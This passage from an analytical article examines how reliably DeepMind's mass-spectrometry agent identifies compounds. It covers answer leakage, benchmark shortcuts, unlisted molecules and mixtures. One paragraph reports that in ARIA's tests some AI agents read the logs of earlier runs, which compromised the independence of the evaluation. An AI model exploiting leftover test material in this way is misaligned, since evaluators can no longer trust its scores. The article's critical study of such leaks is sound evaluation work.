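Either easy lookups or a reliable method of ranking candidates would bring all three models close to 100%, so the scores do not show which case applies. Flash's poor internet-only score suggests that the answers were not easy to find with ordinary web searches, though Flash may have failed to search a spectral library correctly. There is weak evidence against lookups in Carbon's output, because Carbon wrote only about a fifth less with the skills. If it had stopped at a perfect library match, its output should have fallen much more, unless its internet-only runs were already short.

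DeepMind could check this from records it probably has. The agent produces a report of its evidence for each spectrum, so someone could count how many of the roughly 291 correct attempts relied on a library match. The addresses the agent visited would show whether it opened a copy of the record. DeepMind could also measure new spectra of listed compounds and keep them unpublished until after the test, so the agent would have no record to find.

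Other researchers have taken precautions against this kind of leak. Asher and colleagues checked every tool's output to make sure it did not reveal the true structure, and started each compound with an empty context. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, found a different leak while testing AI agents on simulated scientific worlds. Some agents read the logs of earlier runs, so the runs were no longer independent. ARIA then isolated the runs and restricted the agents' memory.

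The same leak could affect DeepMind's three attempts at each spectrum if they shared a workspace. Agents leave files behind. For example, the PubChem skill saves a license notice in the workspace the first time it runs. If a second attempt could read the first one's report, it might repeat the answer without analyzing the spectrum again. Starting every attempt in an empty workspace would prevent this.

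### Can a written procedure replace a stronger model?

If the agents did not look up the answers, the equal scores suggest that a good procedure can make up for a weaker model. With the skills, Flash only had to follow the chemist's usual routine, whereas with internet access alone it had to invent a method.

Small differences in accuracy per step can become large differences in success on a long task. Suppose an identification takes six steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent never recovers from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 74% of attempts (0.95⁶), while one that gets each step right 79% of the time will succeed in only 24%. These per-step rates are invented, but they give totals close to the internet-only scores. If the skills raised both models to 99.5% per step, both would succeed in 97% of attempts.

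This explanation fits the results, since Flash was far behind the frontier models with internet access alone and the gap disappeared with the skills. But the package contains software as well as instructions, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the written procedure. If the scripts automate most of the decisions, Flash may have had little left to do.

Scores near 100% also leave little room for a stronger model to score higher. If a few spectra fit two isomers equally well, even a perfect analyst would miss some of them, and the practical maximum could be close to 97%. This ceiling also limits how much each model could gain from the skills. Argon and Carbon failed 25 to 33% of their internet-only attempts, so they could not have gained more than 33 points. They gained about 90% of the points available to them, and Flash gained at least 96%. The skills were therefore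 very effective for all three models, and the gains in points differ partly because some models had more room to improve.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, two models with the same tools tied on naming structures and on finding starting materials. Their scores were too far below 100% for a ceiling effect to explain the ties. But the two models had also scored almost the same on these tasks without tools, so the ties are only weak evidence that tools reduce the differences between models.

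Flash could therefore plausibly replace a larger model when the method is known and the skills cover every step. It is less likely to when a spectrum requires a judgement that the instructions do not cover, such as recognizing an unusual adduct. DeepMind could test this by giving all three models harder spectra and removing parts of the instructions. If Flash's score fell much faster than Carbon's, that would mean Flash had relied on the instructions for steps that Carbon could do without them.

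## Whether the result extends to unlisted compounds and real samples

All the compounds in DeepMind's test were listed in PubChem and had given clear spectra. According to 杨, the company acknowledges that the Mass Spec Skills agent cannot confirm the structure of a molecule that no database lists, and that it cannot use a tandem spectrum alone to tell apart mirror-image molecules or some very similar isomers.

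### Isomers that need another measurement

A chemist can distinguish similar isomers by adding data from retention time, ion mobility or NMR. Retention time is how long a compound takes to pass through the chromatography column. Theophylline and paraxanthine share a main fragment, but they leave a suitable column at different times. These times depend on the column and the solvent, so the chemist has to run a pure sample of each compound to know which is which. NMR shows more directly how the atoms are connected, but Asher and colleagues point out that tandem mass spectrometry works on traces too small for NMR.

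Mirror-image molecules are harder still to tell apart. The ordinary forms of these three measurements can't distinguish them, because the molecules differ only in handedness. The usual solution is a column packed with a left- or right-handed material, which one form sticks to longer. The difference can matter a great deal. For example, one form of methamphetamine is an over-the-counter decongestant in the United States, while its mirror image is a much stronger stimulant.

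For an unlisted molecule, the agent can still suggest parts of the structure that the fragments support. If caffeine were unlisted, for example, a good report might give the formula C8H10N4O2 and the loss of methyl isocyanate, and leave the positions of the methyl groups undetermined. A chemist could start from there, but the molecule would still be unidentified.

### When the right answer is not on the list

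An agent that meets an unlisted molecule should decline to name a structure. DeepMind's test could not measure whether Gemini does this, because the right answer was always available. Exact match is also the wrong scoring rule for this purpose, because it gives no credit either to an agent that reports only a formula or to one that confidently names the wrong molecule, even though the wrong name could mislead a chemist for months.

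The agent cannot rely on an empty search to detect that a compound is unlisted. Acikalin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS*, removed the correct structure from PubChem for each of the 17,556 test spectra in MassSpecGym, then looked for other molecules with the same formula. They found at least one for all but 200 spectra, or about 1%.

The remaining molecules can also look convincing, because an isomer close to the correct structure may explain most of the peaks. On a smaller benchmark of natural products, Acikalin and colleagues again removed the correct structure and picked the five isomers that best matched features predicted from the spectrum. For at least 73% of spectra, one of the five was within three edits of the correct structure, where an edit breaks two bonds and reconnects their ends differently.

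How much this matters depends on how often the agent names a structure when it should not. Suppose a share L of the molecules in a sample are in the database, and the agent always names a structure for those and is right 97% of the time. Suppose it also names a structure for a share a of the unlisted ones. The share of named structures that are correct is then:

0.97 × L / (L + a × (1 − L))

| Molecules in the database | Agent always names a structure | Names one for a quarter of unlisted molecules | Never names one for an unlisted molecule |
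|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| 70% | 68% | 88% | 97% |
| 50% | 49% | 78% | 97% |

An agent could therefore score 97% in DeepMind's test and be wrong half the time on a sample with many unlisted molecules. DeepMind could test for this by hiding the correct structures from the agent, as Acikalin and colleagues did, and counting how often Gemini still names a molecule. It would also have to check that Gemini doesn't decline to answer more often when the correct structure is listed.

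### How much confidence a match deserves

In 2014, Schymanski and colleagues proposed the five-level scale that many environmental chemists now use to report incomplete identifications.

| Level | What the chemist can report | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed structure | A pure sample gives the same spectrum and retention time |
| 2 | Probable structure | A clear match to a library spectrum (2a), or evidence that fits no other structure (2b) |
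| 3 | Tentative candidate | The fragments support a structure, but other isomers remain possible |
| 4 | Molecular formula | The mass, isotope pattern or fragments leave only one formula |
| 5 | Exact mass | The instrument recorded a signal, and nothing more is certain |

A structure that the agent takes from PubChem and supports with simulated fragments normally belongs at Level 3. Caffeine would stay at Level 3 if the only evidence were the fragments it shares with isocaffeine. The agent can reach Level 2 with a good library match, or with a fragment that rules out every other plausible structure.

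A success rate of 97% does not raise the level of any single answer, because the agent may name the correct isomer even when no peak in the spectrum excludes the alternatives. DeepMind could calculate the success rate at each level by grading the agent's reports from the test, and chemists could use those rates to decide which answers to check first.

### Ranking listed molecules is also hard

MassSpecGym has a task that resembles the database step in Mass Spec Skills. A program receives a spectrum and a list of PubChem molecules with the right formula, and must rank the correct one first. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best specialist program ranked the correct molecule first for 40% of spectra.

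Keeping PubChem's default order, without looking at the spectrum, put the right molecule first 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that chemists tend to measure common or easily made molecules, which differ from the average PubChem entry. They also trained a program to recognize only how each molecule's text notation was formatted. It picked the right answer 99.7% of the time, because the correct structures came from different sources than the wrong ones and followed different conventions. Once every structure had the same format, its score fell to 8%.

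If Gemini mostly ranked PubChem isomers by their fragments, these results make 97% look surprisingly high. Library records of the test compounds could explain part of that figure. The compounds' spectra may also have been unusually easy to interpret. Many molecules in a made-to-order catalogue consist of two or three building blocks joined by an amide or a similar bond. That bond often breaks first, so the fragments can reveal the mass of each block. The fused rings common in natural products tend to break in less obvious ways, so an agent that does well on the catalogue could do much worse on a plant extract.

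PubChem's order may have helped Gemini less than it helped in MassSpecGym, because the catalogue compounds are obscure. A simple test, recommended by Liu and colleagues, is to replace every spectrum with the same constant value and check that the score collapses. They also cite Gupta and Skinnider, who replaced the wrong candidates with molecules that had similar properties to the right one. A program that ignored the spectrum then did little better than chance.

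### Generating a structure without a list

The most relevant evidence on unlisted molecules comes from MassSpecGym's de novo task. An answer counts as correct if it has the right connections between atoms, even if their arrangement in space is wrong. The task has two versions, only one of which supplies the chemical formula.

*MassSpecGym* splits its data so that a program cannot succeed just by remembering a close relative of the test molecule. It measures how different two molecules are by finding the largest network of bonds they share:

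distance = bonds in A + bonds in B − 2 × shared bonds

Caffeine has 15 bonds, theophylline has 14, and they share 14, so their distance is 15 + 14 − 2 × 14 = 1. The benchmark keeps training and test molecules at least 10 apart, so if theophylline were in the training set, caffeine could not be in the test set.

The leading generators work in two stages. An encoder predicts a fingerprint from the spectrum, which is a long list of small structural features with a probability for each. A decoder, trained on many millions of structures without spectra, then generates molecules that have those features. FRIGID's decoder fills in masked parts of a molecule's text notation, compares the fragments the resulting molecule should produce with the measured ones, and revises the parts that fit badly.

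*MS-GPT* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for molecules as its decoder. Because the predicted fingerprint is uncertain, the program applies 20 probability cut-offs for deciding which features are present. The model generates five molecules for each version of the fingerprint, and the program ranks the resulting 100 mainly by how often each structure appears and how well it fits the predicted features.

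The first version of the MS-GPT paper reported a Top-1 accuracy of 23.9% with the formula supplied, which Asher and colleagues still cite as the best result. Zhao and colleagues have since revised it to 10.2% because of a problem with the encoder, which came from FRIGID. Its developers had trained it partly on simulated spectra of molecules chosen because they resembled the test molecules. They had excluded the test molecules themselves, but the encoder was still trained on the kinds of structure in the test.

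Liu and colleagues found problems of this sort in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported MassSpecGym results in its first year. Some involved leaked information or shortcuts, and others were programming errors. For example, a widely copied encoder failed to ignore the blank entries that pad short spectra for batch processing. The generator MolForge scored 31.8% with one version of that encoder.

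| Generator, formula supplied | Top-1 with the earlier encoder | Top-1 with a corrected encoder |
|---|---|---|
| FRIGID | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| MS-GPT | 23.9% | 10.2% |
| MolForge | 31.8% | 3.3% |

Even the corrected scores depend partly on molecules in the decoder's training data that closely resemble the test molecules. When Zhao and colleagues trained MS-GPT's decoder from scratch on a smaller collection without these similar molecules, the score fell from 10.2% to 8.5%. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the encoder's fingerprint was poor, but the decoder still produced exactly the right molecule because its training data included an almost identical one.

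The correction probably also affects the experiment by Asher and colleagues, who ran MS-GPT and FRIGID in August 2026. If they used the earlier encoder, as their 23.9% figure suggests, their agents' scores on undocumented compounds overstate how well the agents would do on unfamiliar chemistry. The finding that a language model needs a source of candidates does not depend on those exact scores.

Acikalin and colleagues report the highest recent figure, 30.2%, for GEMS, which starts from up to five known isomers and improves them with repeated bond edits. The correct structure was never among the starting molecules, so every success required at least one edit. The score fell to 23.9% when they also removed starting molecules similar to the answer. But GEMS uses an encoder released with FRIGID, apparently the one that caused the earlier problem, so both figures may fall with a corrected encoder.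 The approach itself suits unlisted molecules well, since many of them are probably similar in structure to a compound in PubChem.

All these scores apply only when the chemist knows the formula. Zhao and colleagues tested MS-GPT with formulas predicted by another program, which was right for only 39% of spectra, and top-1 accuracy fell to 5.4%. Spreading the same number of guesses over the five most likely formulas raised it to 6.8%. An isotope pattern or a more accurate instrument could narrow the options for the formula, but a chemist with an unlisted molecule should expect far less than 97% from any current generator working alone.

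New drug metabolites should be easier to identify than most unlisted molecules, because the chemist often knows which drug they came from. Knowing the drug narrows the possibilities, much as the starting material did in Anthropic's NMR problems. A chemist identifying a pollutant in river water has no known starting compound to work from.

### Mixtures and weak signals

Blood and soil contain thousands of compounds, and the instrument can't always isolate one at a time. It typically selects all ions within a range about one m/z unit wide. Coffee, for example, contains both caffeine (m/z 195.0877) and ferulic acid (m/z 195.0652). If they left the column together, both would be fragmented in the collision chamber and their fragments would appear in the same spectrum.

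A careful agent could notice this, because ferulic acid loses water to give a peak at 177.0546, and no combination of caffeine's atoms fits that mass within 5 ppm. The agent should then report two compounds. An agent that assumes there is only one might treat the extra peak as noise, or reject caffeine for another molecule that appears to explain every peak. Two overlapping isomers would be harder to spot, because every fragment would fit the same formula.

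An agent can also mistake accidental fragments for intact molecules. If caffeine breaks up before the instrument selects its precursor, the fragment at 138.0662 has the same formula and mass as protonated isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, so a database search would return isoniazid as a candidate. That ion's own fragments should count against isoniazid. A better clue is that the signal appears at the same time as caffeine's, but an agent that receives one spectrum at a time cannot see this.

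DeepMind's test left out spectra with only a few peaks, which compounds present in tiny amounts often produce. These compounds may include the ones a researcher cares about most, such as a trace of a new pollutant. A laboratory could measure how little of a compound the agent needs by adding known compounds to a blood extract in smaller and smaller amounts. The laboratory would know the right answers, and the agent would still have to identify the compounds against the background of a real sample.

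### Thousands of spectra in one study

DeepMind stopped each run after an hour. Most successful runs may have been much shorter, but neither 杨 nor EconoTimes gives typical times. One agent working through 5,000 spectra would need about 208 days if each took the full hour, or about 17 days if each took five minutes. At that faster rate, 20 agents working in parallel could finish in about 21 hours.

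MS-GPT takes 2.8 seconds per spectrum on a single graphics processor, so it would process the same study in under four hours. A laboratory could reduce the agent's work by grouping near-identical spectra first, since the instrument often records the same compound many times.

Checking the results could take longer than producing them. EconoTimes reports that chemists are still responsible for reviewing the agent's candidates. At five minutes per report, one chemist would need more than ten working weeks to review 5,000. Even if the agent were right 97% of the time, about 150 reports would name the wrong molecule, and the chemist would not know which. The agent would save far more time if it also reliably flagged doubtful answers.
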